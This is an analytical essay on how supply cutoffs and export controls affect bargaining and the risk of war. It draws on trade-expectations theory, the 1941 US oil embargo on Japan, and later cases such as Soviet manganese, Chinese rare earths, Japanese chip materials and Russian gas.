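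The Busan terms also gave each government a reason to prepare new controls before the next negotiation. Both governments mainly suspended their latest measures and kept most of the older ones. China suspended the October package, which had barely begun, and kept the April licences. The United States suspended a rule that was six weeks old and kept its chip controls from 2022 and 2023. A government that brings a new restriction to the next summit will have something it can give up without losing much.

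The truce also covers only particular rules, so each side can press the other without formally breaking it. BIS could restrict rented chips while keeping the Affiliates Rule suspended, and MOFCOM could list ten American firms while keeping its rare earth controls suspended. Beijing says the new chip rule violates what the two presidents agreed. Washington can say that it promised nothing beyond its suspension, which remains in place.

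Companies have to plan for the end of a suspension. A magnet buyer who knows that stricter controls could return in January has much the same reason to look for another supplier as one who faces them now, so China loses some future customers even while the controls are suspended. In other industries, the truce has slowed moves out of China. Kelly and Hirson mention reports that some American firms paused plans to move production elsewhere once tariffs on Chinese goods had fallen to about the level of those on South-East Asian goods. Tariffs can make goods from one country more expensive, but a factory that cannot get dysprosium has to stop, and its owner still has to plan for that risk after a few months of calm.

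## When cutting off supply leads to war

Most buyers who lose a supplier find another or learn to do without, but a state can also take what it needs by force. Force becomes more tempting when the state no longer expects the supply to return, its stocks are running down, and its army or navy can reach another source. Suppose a country has fuel for 18 months and needs six months to capture an oilfield and get it working. If fighting does not change its fuel use, it has a year to decide. If fighting triples its fuel use, the campaign will take all of its fuel, so it has to attack at once or give up the option. Any time spent negotiating then uses up fuel the country would need for fighting, even if the talks are going well.

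### Trade expectations

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals point out that trading partners lose income when they fight. Realists answer that a country that relies on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may fight to control them. The political scientist Dale Copeland combined the two views in his theory of trade expectations, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that trade keeps the peace as long as the dependent state expects it to continue, but that dependence pushes the state towards war if it expects to lose the trade.

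In Copeland's example, a state has an economy of 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts off trade, its economy falls to 85, because it has specialised and no longer makes the goods it was importing. Its dependence is 25 units, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would lose. The state might think that war would leave it with 95 after all costs. If *q* is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth 110*q* + 85(1 − *q*), which is more than 95 only if *q* is above 40 percent. A state that thinks the chance is lower than that could choose war even while trade is at its peak.

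Copeland tested the theory on 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, and claims support in 86.7 percent of the cases he considers relevant. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three critical reviews of the book and Copeland's reply. In the most damaging criticism, Benjamin Fordham points out that nearly all the cases ended in a crisis or a war, so the sample leaves out long quiet periods such as relations between the United States and Britain after 1896. Gloomy expectations often preceded conflict in Copeland's cases, but the 86.7 percent figure does not measure how often states with such expectations stayed at peace, which we would need to know to apply the theory to China.

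In Copeland's example, a state whose economy was worth 100 before it began trading falls to 85 when its trade is cut off. Patrick Shea objects that the state can rebuild the industries it gave up, so it should eventually get back to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals will have grown in the meantime, and a great power cares about its relative position. This reply is more convincing for a state that expects to fight its rivals than for one that mainly wants to be rich. Richard Maass notes that in most of Copeland's cases the two powers were competing to dominate a third region, and the trade between them mattered less. Japan and the United States also fit that description, since they quarrelled mainly over China and South-East Asia.

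### A promise the stronger state cannot make

Copeland's theory depends on expectations but does not fully explain where they come from. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) traces them to a commitment problem. In its model, a hegemon controls access to resources that a weaker challenger needs. The challenger invests, the hegemon proposes how to divide the proceeds, and the challenger accepts or fights. Even if the challenger accepts, the hegemon can later take more through tariffs or sanctions. Nothing can stop it from doing so, and the challenger knows this when it invests.

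The challenger can demand no more in peace than it could expect to win by fighting. If it has a 30 percent chance of victory, it keeps about 30 percent of what any extra investment earns, so it invests too little. Suppose that investing *I* produces 20√*I*. A country that kept all the output would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. A challenger with a 30 percent share would invest 9 and produce 60, for a net gain of 51 split between the two countries. The loss under peace is therefore 49. With a 60 percent chance of victory, the challenger would invest 36 and produce 120, and the loss would be 16.

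War ends the waste, because the winner keeps everything and invests in full. In the simplest version of the model, with two periods that count equally, war follows if fighting would cost the two countries together less than peace wastes. A weaker challenger is more likely to end up at war because, although its chances of winning are poor, the hegemon takes so much of its output in peace that it has little to lose. It may even fight while its economy is catching up, when most theories predict that a rising state will wait. Japan's economy, for example, grew from 15 percent of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940.

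In the model, the winner can use what it wins and the challenger has no economic weapon of its own. Both assumptions nearly fit Japan in 1941.

### Japan's oil

Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The United States produced 63 percent of the world's oil. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced 3 percent but were the only other convenient source large enough to supply Japan.

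Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues that American officials deliberately encouraged Japan's dependence on American oil. In the 1920s they helped American oil companies become Japan's main supplier, partly to keep Britain from holding that position. Howard Lutnick's hope of getting China "addicted" to American chips follows the same reasoning.

Washington tightened its controls in steps over three years. The dates below come mainly from *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024).

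| Date | American measure | What Japan was doing |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938 | Government asks firms not to sell Japan aircraft arms and parts | Fighting a full-scale war in China, begun in July 1937 |
| December 1939 | Request extended to aluminium, molybdenum and equipment for making aviation fuel | Still fighting in China |
| July 1940 | Licences for aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal | Pressing the Dutch East Indies for more oil |
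| September 1940 | All iron and steel scrap added | Occupying northern Indochina, allying with Germany and Italy |
| Early 1941 | Copper, brass, zinc, nickel and potash added | Preparing to move south |
| July 1941 | Japanese assets frozen | Occupying southern Indochina |
| August 1941 | No more licences for oil | Debating war |

The steps did not persuade Japan to stop. Okazaki and Okubo cite the historian Akio Watanabe, who argues that half-measures made American intentions harder to read and strengthened the hawks in Tokyo. The hawks thought Japan could manage for a while under sanctions and then become self-sufficient by taking South-East Asia.

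Washington also made it harder for Japan to produce its own fuel. In December 1939 it stopped the sale of plans and technology for making high-quality aviation fuel, and American oil engineers left Japan. Germany, the other possible supplier of equipment, was keeping its own for the war in Europe. Japan's synthetic fuel programme used up steel and labour and produced very little, while Germany's met most of German needs. Lehmann sees the American measures as a deliberate effort to keep Japan dependent, and the timing supports him. American exports of crude and fuel oil to Japan were falling anyway, from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940.

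### The freeze

Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 25 July 1941 (Record gives the 26th). Japan now needed an American licence to buy oil and a permit to release the dollars to pay for it. On 1 August strict licensing effectively banned these purchases. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

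Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely. In Record's account, Roosevelt wanted to use the licences to restrict Japan's supply now and then, and had warned that a full embargo would drive Japan to attack the East Indies. Officials such as Dean Acheson at the State Department then refused every application. Roosevelt learned of this after meeting Winston Churchill in August and let it stand. Lehmann thinks Roosevelt intended a full embargo and used the confusion as cover. He notes that Roosevelt had the existing oil licences revoked, and that Churchill described the president's plan as negotiating to gain time while keeping the economic measures in full force.

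The difference matters a great deal for judging Roosevelt but does little to explain what Japan did. Japanese officials could see that no licences came, but they could not have known whether a president, a committee or a few determined men in the Treasury and State Departments were responsible.

### What Tokyo decided

Japan had oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought. At an imperial conference on 6 September 1941, the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, said that liquid fuel stocks would "reach bottom by June or July of next year" even under strict rationing. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces would run out of oil in two years. Although these estimates were far apart, both led Japan's leaders to conclude that waiting would weaken the country.

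The Japanese navy had another reason to act quickly. Its tonnage was about 70 percent of the U.S. Navy's in late 1941, and the Japanese navy expected that ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because the United States was building so many ships.

Japan's civilian and military leaders met 56 times between April and December to discuss going to war. Few of them expected to defeat the United States. They hoped to take the oil, tin and rubber of South-East Asia, fortify the islands around it, and make the war so long and bloody that Americans would settle. They were right that time was on America's side, but disastrously wrong to believe that Americans were too soft for a long war.

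On 5 November 1941 Japan's leaders confirmed that they would go to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by the end of November. They offered to make no armed advance in South-East Asia beyond Indochina in return for restored trade, guaranteed oil and a free hand in China. Washington's note of 26 November asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that they would next be told to give up Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931, and that a Japan dependent on American oil could never refuse a later demand. This is the commitment problem that Monteiro and Debs describe. Even a generous American offer would have left Japan relying on the next president to honour it.

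Japan's ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed a smaller bargain that would restore the position before July 1941, with Japan out of southern Indochina and the oil flowing again. The heads of the American army and navy liked the proposal because it would give them more time to strengthen their defences in the Pacific. The American government never took it up, and on 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized Southeast Asia.

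### Did the embargo cause the war?

Japan had been fighting for its own aims for years before anyone cut off its oil. Army officers who had studied the First World War wanted an empire that could supply itself, which was one reason Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japan conquered territory to escape dependence, foreign governments responded with restrictions, and the restrictions made more conquest seem necessary. Japan's ambition started the cycle, and Record also calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, although he blames both sides for the final descent into war.

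The embargo was also a response to Japan's move south. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference had approved the advance into southern Indochina and declared that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. The embargo therefore cannot explain why Japan went south, but it helps explain why an advance that might have stopped in Indochina, at least for a time, became an attack on the East Indies and the United States within five months. Supporters of war drew a deadline from the oil figures and cited it in almost every meeting for which we have records.

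Copeland adds that Japan would probably have fought someone in any case. He argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions because Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was close to collapse under the German invasion. On that view, the cutoff decided which war Japan fought. In the same exchange, Shea objects that if fear of future losses drives states to war, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Copeland answers that states want to avoid escalation and try diplomacy first, as Japan did three times. That is plausible, but it means the theory explains little about timing. Japan's remaining oil stocks explain the date of the attack better than its expectations about trade do.

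Fordham also argues that years of political assassinations in Japan had removed or frightened moderate politicians, leaving the men who judged the embargo in 1941 unusually unwilling to accept a lesser place in the world. A different cabinet looking at the same oil figures might have taken Nomura's bargain.

Japan also had very little to threaten in return. Its planners thought it could retaliate against Western property in China, which would have hurt some companies but would not have stopped any American factories. Without using force, Japan could not do the United States serious harm in response to the embargo. If it had controlled something that American industry could not do without, the two countries might have agreed to ease both cutoffs, as China and the United States did in London in June 2025.

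### What recurs between the United States and China

American controls on Japan before the Pacific war closely resemble those on China today in some ways. In both cases Washington tightened its controls over several years, through licences that officials could refuse without announcing a new policy. It also tried to stop the target from becoming self-sufficient, withholding refinery technology from Japan and lithography machines and design software from China. The Dutch joined in both times. American officials disagreed about the purpose of the controls in both cases, and the target had to guess which side would win.

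On paper, the chip controls may offer Beijing less hope of relief than the oil embargo offered Tokyo. Washington told Japan what it would have to do to get its oil back, although that meant giving up its empire in China. Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible gave Beijing no conditions to meet. In practice Washington has been more flexible, and its H20 and H200 decisions gave Beijing reason to think that the next restriction might also be negotiable.

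The most important difference from Japan in 1941 is that China can reply in kind, so Beijing can respond to a cutoff without going to war. Japan's planning board could name the month when the oil would run out, but China would face no such date after a chip cutoff, because installed chips keep working. Unlike Japan, China is also not fighting a large war that uses up the goods being cut off.

American dependence on heavy rare earths resembles Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, since factories use them up and China supplies nearly all of them. But a few years' supply of dysprosium is much easier to store than a navy's fuel, and the United States has chips and much else to bargain with. It also has no nearby refinery to seize. For China, the equivalent of the East Indies, which Japan seized for their oil, would be Taiwan's chip plants, which need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep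 running.

In 2018, Monteiro and Debs expected economic ties between the United States and China to favour peace, on two conditions. The first was nuclear deterrence, since nuclear weapons make war far more destructive than Japan's leaders could have imagined. The second was the World Trade Organization, which they thought would make it harder for Washington to single China out. Washington has since done so with both chip controls and tariffs, which weakens the second condition and leaves the forecast more dependent on nuclear deterrence.

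### The fragmentation paradox

Japan's story suggests that sudden cutoffs are dangerous. The United States and China are mostly reducing their dependence on each other gradually, but Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) find in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that this can also make war more likely. They start from the liberal idea that trade raises the cost of war, and ask which side makes concessions to avoid one.

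In the model, two countries fall into a dispute. Each leader knows roughly what war would cost both economies, but not how willing the other country is to bear that cost. They bargain, and the country that seems to have more to lose makes a concession, so each leader has a reason to claim that war would not hurt their country much. Modest bluffing wins a better deal, but if both leaders bluff too much, no concession satisfies both and they go to war, even though both would have preferred a settlement.

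The central quantity is the opportunity cost of war, the share of a country's consumption that a war would destroy. Call it *A* for the United States and *B* for China, and let *h* measure how much the leaders hide from each other. Then

chance of peace = ((*A* + *B*) ÷ *h*)², up to a maximum of 1

average American concession = (*A* − *B*) ÷ 2

If the United States buys less from China, *A* falls. A war would then do the United States less damage, so it can concede less. But China loses sales to America, so *B* falls too. With *A* + *B* lower, both governments have less reason to be careful, and peace is less likely.

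Mayer and colleagues fit the model to trade between the United States and China from 1995 to 2020. They assume a conventional war that cuts output by 13 percent and makes trade between the two countries much more expensive. The share of consumption America would lose by going to war rose as it bought more from China, and peaked at 14.4 percent in 2014. China stood to lose a larger share in the 1990s, and its concessions to keep the peace were then worth an average of 0.2 percent of American consumption. The gap had closed by about 2015, so trade had made war less likely but had also ended Washington's bargaining advantage.

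They then simulate a rise in American tariffs from the 2018 level. Increasing the cost of selling Chinese goods to the United States by 25 percent lowers the chance of settling a dispute peacefully from 100 percent to about 97 percent. This small amount of decoupling is enough because the formula depends on the square of *A* + *B*, which falls by about 3 percent when *A* + *B* falls by 1.5 percent. The average war that breaks out in the model costs the United States about 3.5 percent of consumption, so a 3-percentage-point rise in the chance of war means an expected loss of about 0.1 percent of consumption.

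The saving on concessions is clear in the theory but tiny in the simulation, where America's and China's costs of war fall together and the difference between them hardly changes. Washington would be taking on more risk for almost no extra bargaining power.

A large buyer can push down the prices it pays by raising tariffs, so the best American tariff increase would be 13 percent if the risk of war were ignored. Including that risk lowers it to 8 percent. Both figures leave out Chinese retaliation.

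Mayer and colleagues get a best tariff of 8 percent by assuming that in 2018 the two countries were certain to settle any dispute peacefully. If peace is less certain, the best tariff rises, because it becomes more valuable to reduce the damage from a war that may happen anyway. The best tariff reaches 13 percent only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60 percent. So on their figures, a government would have to be very pessimistic before the danger of war justified higher tariffs than ordinary economics recommends.

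### How far to trust the 8 percent

Nobody has measured how safe the world was in 2018, so Mayer and colleagues treat *h* as a free parameter and suggest that intelligence agencies could supply a better value. They set *h* at the point where peace is only just certain, so any fall in trade creates some risk. Had they made *h* 2 percent smaller, the 25 percent increase would have left peace certain, and the best tariff would have been close to 13 percent again. The paradox is therefore strongest when peace is only just certain, and weaker when the world is either safer or more dangerous.

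Trade also accounts for only a small part of the cost of war in the model. Of the 14.4 percent cost at the peak, about 1.3 points came from broken trade links and nearly all the rest from the assumed destruction. A nuclear war would further reduce both the trade share and the effect of any tariff on the chance of peace. Even the best tariff improves American welfare by no more than about 0.1 percent of consumption.

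Finally, a tariff is a poor stand-in for a cutoff. In the model, buyers who face higher prices move smoothly to other suppliers, and nobody runs out of anything. A carmaker without magnets cannot switch suppliers so easily in the short run, so the calibration probably understates how much the two countries stood to lose from a break. The model also leaves out falling stocks and the date by which a leader must decide. In 1941 these turned a loss of trade into a timetable for war, and they would make a sudden cutoff more dangerous than the same loss spread over ten years.

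## What countries did when supplies were cut off in the past

After its oil supply was cut off in 1941, Japan used force to take the only other source within its reach. In later decades, countries that lost a supplier bought from someone else, used less, or paid for new mines and plants, and some ended up hardly worse off. The closest precedent for the present standoff is from the early Cold War, when the United States restricted sales of industrial goods to the Soviet Union, which held back minerals in response.

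### Soviet manganese

Steelmakers need manganese to remove impurities and harden the metal, and no substitute works well enough. In 1948 American mines produced about a fifth of the manganese the country used. The Soviet Union supplied 34 percent of the imported ore, according to remarks by Norwood Melcher of the US Bureau of Mines in the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *Manganese* (1952).

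Washington began restricting strategic exports to the Soviet bloc in March 1948, and late that year Soviet ore shipments collapsed. Moscow announced no embargo, but the Greymouth Evening Star's *America Permits Export of Oil Plant to Soviet* (1949) described an "unofficial embargo" on manganese and chrome. Strishkov and Levine's *The Manganese Industry of the U.S.S.R* (1987) reproduces Soviet trade figures showing that 422,000 tonnes of manganese ore went to the United States in 1948, 49,000 in 1949, 56,000 in 1950 and none from 1951. They say Moscow was apparently withholding strategic supplies on purpose. The timing supports this, as does the fact that Moscow did not sell the ore to anyone else.

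In January 1949 the Ashburton Guardian's *Exports Reduced* (1949) warned that the decline in Soviet manganese exports threatened American steel production, but the shortage never came. Under the headline *American Industry Solves Problem*, a Utah newspaper reported that the Soviet share of manganese imports had fallen from about 15 percent in the first four months of 1949 to 1 percent a year later, while total imports rose 24 percent. The newspaper was right that the Soviet share fell, but its comparison misses most of the drop from 34 percent, which had already happened by early 1949.

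Sources differ on how quickly other suppliers filled the gap. Melcher said that ore imports rose by about 290,000 short tons in 1949 and by about the same amount in 1950. A later official series, which counts the metal contained in both ore and alloys, shows imports falling 11 percent in 1949 and then rising 39 percent in 1950. By both measures, the United States was importing more manganese within two years than before the cutoff.

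The new ore came from India, South Africa, the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Brazil. Railways limited the supply more than mines did. India's railways had not recovered from the Second World War, and South African miners could not get enough wagons. American mills also stretched their supplies by using alloy with less than the standard 78 percent manganese, which required more handling and more work to remove carbon. They made millions of tons of steel this way in 1951 without any loss of quality.

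Stocks also helped, since at the end of 1949 American companies and the government together held about 1.5 million tonnes of manganese, nearly two years' use, and they added to it during the cutoff. The price of imported manganese, adjusted for inflation, rose about 10 percent in 1949, and in 1950 it was a third above its 1948 level. The Korean War and the government's stockpiling explain some of the later increase.

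The Soviet Union gained very little by cutting manganese shipments to the United States. In September 1949 Washington approved the sale of $500,000 worth of oilfield equipment, which the New York Times took as a sign of a thaw. But a secret State Department report of February 1951, in the CIA's *Processing and Manufacturing* file, recommended tighter controls, along with loans and grants to develop other sources of supply. The United States had been buying two-thirds of the Soviet Union's manganese exports. The Soviet Union found few other buyers at first, and its total manganese exports fell from 621,000 tonnes in 1948 to 177,000 in 1951.

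Soviet manganese exports returned to their 1948 level in 1954, mainly through sales to Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union also resumed sales to Western customers, partly because it needed foreign currency and Britain had sharply cut its purchases of Soviet grain. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had imported 93,000 tons of Soviet manganese ore in the year to May 1954, after none the year before. American buyers never returned, and by the 1980s the Soviet Union was running short of high-grade ore and importing some.

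### The return of Soviet chrome

Chrome ore, which steelmakers need for stainless steel, had a different outcome. According to NATO's *Chromium* (1963), Soviet sales to the United States stopped around 1950 and resumed in 1958, but soon lapsed again. Soviet sellers did much better in Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union and Albania together raised their share of world exports from 11 percent in 1955 to 22 percent in 1960, while Turkey's share fell from 23 to 12 percent.

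Prices fell as well. Ore from Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) sold for $56 a ton in the United States at the start of 1957 and $35 at the start of 1960. Part of the fall came from weaker demand, since world demand dipped in 1958 and Washington cut its stockpile purchases from 613,000 tons in 1953 to 43,000 in 1959. But the price had not recovered by 1960, when world exports were back above their 1957 level, so cheap Soviet ore probably contributed too.

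In early 1963 the press reported new contracts to supply the United States with at least 80,000 tons of Soviet ore. Mining companies in Turkey and Rhodesia complained of dumping and warned that many mines would have to close. The companies had an interest in making this forecast, and NATO recorded no closures. NATO's economists thought the American stockpile could cover military needs but worried about civilian industry if the West came to depend on Soviet ore in the long term. A CIA brief from May was titled *Soviet Sales of Chromite to the Free World Continue to Increase*.

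American steelmakers then lost one of their best sources of chrome when the United Nations imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence in 1965. By about 1970 the Soviet Union, which had cut off chrome shipments to the United States two decades earlier, supplied roughly half of the high-grade chrome ore that the United States imported. To reduce this dependence, Congress passed the Byrd Amendment in 1971, which let Rhodesian chrome back in despite the UN sanctions that the United States had voted for.

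The Office of Technology Assessment's *Strategic Materials* (1985) reported that the United States imported virtually all of its chromium and manganese from a world market dominated by southern Africa and the Soviet Union. It found that few of the technical alternatives could be put to use immediately if supplies stopped.

### Did China embargo Japan in 2010?

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, called Senkaku in Japan and Diaoyu in China. Japan arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong. Later that month Japanese companies reported that Chinese ports were holding up rare earths bound for Japan. At the time, China produced more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and Japan was its largest customer.

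Beijing denied that it had stopped anything. The main evidence against this is a survey by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), described in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018). METI wrote to 152 firms, and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty. About a third said Chinese customs had denied them export licences, and nearly half said officials had stopped their goods in the customs area. Firms with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, but that is unlikely to be the only reason all 31 reported difficulty.

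The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston doubted that there was an embargo because rare earth arrivals recorded at Japanese ports did not fall as an embargo would imply. Smuggling weakens his argument, because industry estimates attribute nearly half of China's rare earth exports before 2010 to illegal mines, and smuggled metal could have filled a gap in the legal trade. Chinese officials probably obstructed shipments for some weeks but did not stop them all.

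China had also been cutting its export quotas for all countries, and in July 2010 it reduced the quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent. The prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by the summer of 2011, long after any embargo on Japan had ended, so the quotas and panic buying probably raised prices more than any embargo did.

### How Japan adjusted

The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes chose this episode because China should have won easily. They found that Japan avoided most of the harm, and concluded that a supplier's market share is a poor guide to how effective its sanctions will be unless one also studies how the rest of the market adjusts. Buyers can run down stocks, redesign products or find dealers who evade the rules.

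Vekasi tested whether the embargo itself, and not just quotas and prices, drove Japan to diversify. She measured how widely Japan and the United States spread their imports, using an index that is 0 when one country supplies everything and approaches 1 when many share the trade. Japan's index rose from about 0.2 before 2010 to about 0.6 by 2014, and America's from 0.2 to about 0.4. Her statistical model used monthly data from 2005 to 2014 and accounted for Chinese prices relative to world prices, unused quota, and the embargo, which it treated as starting after September 2010. In the model, the embargo raised Japan's index by 0.144 and America's by only 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. Quotas and relative prices had no clear effect on either country once the model included the embargo.

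The comparison with the United States is the best part of the test, because Japan and the United States faced the same quotas and price spike, but China had threatened only Japan. The embargo variable is less convincing because it stays on for every later month, so it also captures the Japanese government's subsidies and the new mines that happened to open in those years. The model also can't show whether there was an embargo, since it would give the same result if Japanese firms had only believed there was one.

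Japan's trade ministry, METI, offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies for 160 projects, aiming to cut reliance on China by a third. Of these, 65 aimed to use less or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven sought new sources of supply. Separately, in 2011 a state-owned resources agency and the trading company Sojitz invested $250 million in Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia.

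By early 2018 China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had fallen from over 90 percent to about 60 percent by weight, and Japan was spending more on imports from the rest of Asia than on imports from China. These figures somewhat overstate the change, because much of what Japan bought from Vietnam came from Chinese mines.

Rare earth prices had lost most of their gains by 2013. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's quotas, and Beijing dropped them the next year. Molycorp, which had reopened America's only large rare earth mine during the boom, filed for bankruptcy in June 2015. Lynas came close to failing too, but its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay.

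China also learned from the 2010 embargo. Florence Yang, a political scientist in Taiwan, argues that Beijing countered Japan's efforts and tightened its hold on the industry, partly because it had failed to control prices. It had already begun to merge more than 2,000 mines into six state-owned groups and to close illegal ones. Buyers therefore had fewer smugglers to turn to in 2025, which may help explain why the export licensing rules of that April shut car plants within weeks while the 2010 embargo did not.

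### China restricts Japan again in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law would allow its armed forces to fight. On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban covers the rare earths that already needed licences. In February MOFCOM also put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list, including several units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

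MOFCOM said civilian buyers had no reason to worry, but press reports described delays for ordinary companies as well. The two sides again disagreed about how much of the supply had stopped.

The dispute showed that Japan's effort had stalled. China still supplied roughly 60 percent of its rare earths, about the same as in 2018, and nearly all of its dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy rare earths. The 60 percent figure is a share by weight, so it can hide dependence on elements imported in small amounts. Suppose a country imports 95 tonnes of light rare earths and 5 tonnes of heavy ones, all from China. If it replaces 40 tonnes of the light ones with supplies from elsewhere, its overall dependence falls to 60 percent, but it still gets all of its heavy rare earths from China. Takahide Kiuchi of the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a three-month stoppage of Chinese rare earths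 would cost Japan about 660 billion yen, or 0.11 percent of its annual output.

Japan was still better off than it would have been without Lynas, which began producing small amounts of dysprosium in 2025, although getting that far took fifteen years.

### Chip materials for South Korea

Japan had imposed a cutoff of this kind seven years earlier. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese firms in wartime, Japan began requiring individual export licences, which could take 90 days, for three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed. It supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and of fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. It also supplied about 44 percent of South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride, a gas or acid that etches and cleans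 wafers.

No South Korean chip plant stopped production. Japan granted some export licences, and Samsung bought photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by a Japanese company. The South Korean government promised trillions of won for materials research, and the Korean firm Soulbrain was mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride by early 2020. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020.

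Japanese companies remained South Korea's main suppliers of photoresist, and South Korea still depended on them for the most advanced grades when Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, by contrast, had lost most of a valuable market in South Korea over a dispute that the two governments settled by other means.

### Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its state company Gazprom stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022. Gazprom then reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, in June and July and stopped it at the end of August. A month later, explosions wrecked most of the pipeline. The European benchmark price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August, when it had usually been around €20 in the decade before.

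Europe made up for the lost Russian gas within about a year, partly by using less. Gas demand fell about 13 percent in 2022, and imports of liquefied gas by ship rose by more than half. Germany, which had no terminal for such ships, opened one in December, ten months after deciding to build it. Governments set aside more than €600 billion to shield households and firms from high energy prices. Europe was also lucky that the winter was mild and that China, under pandemic lockdowns, was buying less liquefied gas. For some of its supply, Europe outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh.

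Russia gained at first, and Gazprom made a record profit in the first half of 2022 because prices rose much faster than its sales fell. In 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years, and Russia's share of EU gas imports was below a fifth. A supplier of something as valuable as gas can earn more while it cuts deliveries, at least for a few months. China could gain much less this way, because its rare earth trade is small.

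### What made replacement quick, and what undid it

| Cutoff | Supplier's share of imports before | Replacement | Price | Supplier's position later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet manganese to the United States, 1948–51 | 34% | Within two years | Up by a third by 1950 | Never regained the American market |
| Soviet chrome to the United States, about 1950 | 42%, by a press report | Bought elsewhere while stockpiling | Rose until 1957, then fell by over a third | About half of high-grade imports by 1970 |
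| Chinese rare earths to Japan, 2010 | Over 90% | Partial after seven years | Up about tenfold, then fell back | About 60%, and nearly all heavy rare earths |
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, 2019 | 44% | About a year | Little lasting change | Lost over 80% of sales by 2020 |
| Japanese photoresist to South Korea, 2019 | Over 90% | Hardly begun by 2023 | Little lasting change | Still the main supplier |
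| Russian gas to the EU, 2022 | About 45% | About a year, with lower use | Up more than tenfold, then fell back | Under 20% |

Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride and photoresist in the same month, and Seoul offered money to replace both. Korean firms already knew how to handle hydrogen fluoride and had to learn to make it purer. But photoresist makers adjust their recipes with each chip company over years, and Korean firms could not gain that experience in time, even with the money. Manganese was easier to replace than either, because American furnaces could use ore from India or Ghana with small changes.

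The number of other producers matters as much as the difficulty of the work. In the substitution formula, with an elasticity of 5, losing a supplier that provides 34 percent of an input raises the input's cost by 11 percent, close to the 10 percent rise in the real price of manganese in the first year. Rare earth prices rose tenfold, far more than the 78 percent given by the formula, even though China never stopped selling, because no one else had the refineries to supply much more. Europe in 2022 could outbid other customers in a large world market, but Japan in 2010 had no such market to buy from.

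Stockpiles gave countries time to adjust in the manganese and gas cases, and high prices drew in new suppliers. But mines that open because of high prices struggle when prices fall, as Molycorp did. Lynas survived the same fall with lenders who cared more about Japan's supply than about a quick return. State money may do more good after a crisis, when concern about supply has faded, than during it.

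Buyers can abandon a replacement supplier when the original one returns with lower prices, as they did with Soviet chrome. Moscow mainly wanted foreign currency and did not intend to trap anyone. The Soviet ore was cheaper, and each company had little reason to pay extra for its country's security. To guard against this, the EU adopted a law in January 2026 that phases out the remaining Russian gas by late 2027, since price alone would not have kept it out.

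### Threats that leave no record

In all of these cases, the supplier carried out its threat. A government that gives in as soon as it is threatened has every reason to keep quiet, and so does the government that threatened it. Suppose suppliers make 100 threats. In 40 cases, the target gives in at once and nobody hears of it. The suppliers carry out the other 60 threats, and in 45 of those cases the target finds another source and refuses to yield. Historians would calculate a failure rate of 75%, when the true rate was 45%.

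Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, found in 2003 that targets of American economic pressure conceded more often when threatened with sanctions than after sanctions began. The cases above leave out threats that worked, so on balance they probably make cutoffs look weaker than they are. There is also some bias the other way, because people rarely write about cutoffs that buyers barely noticed.

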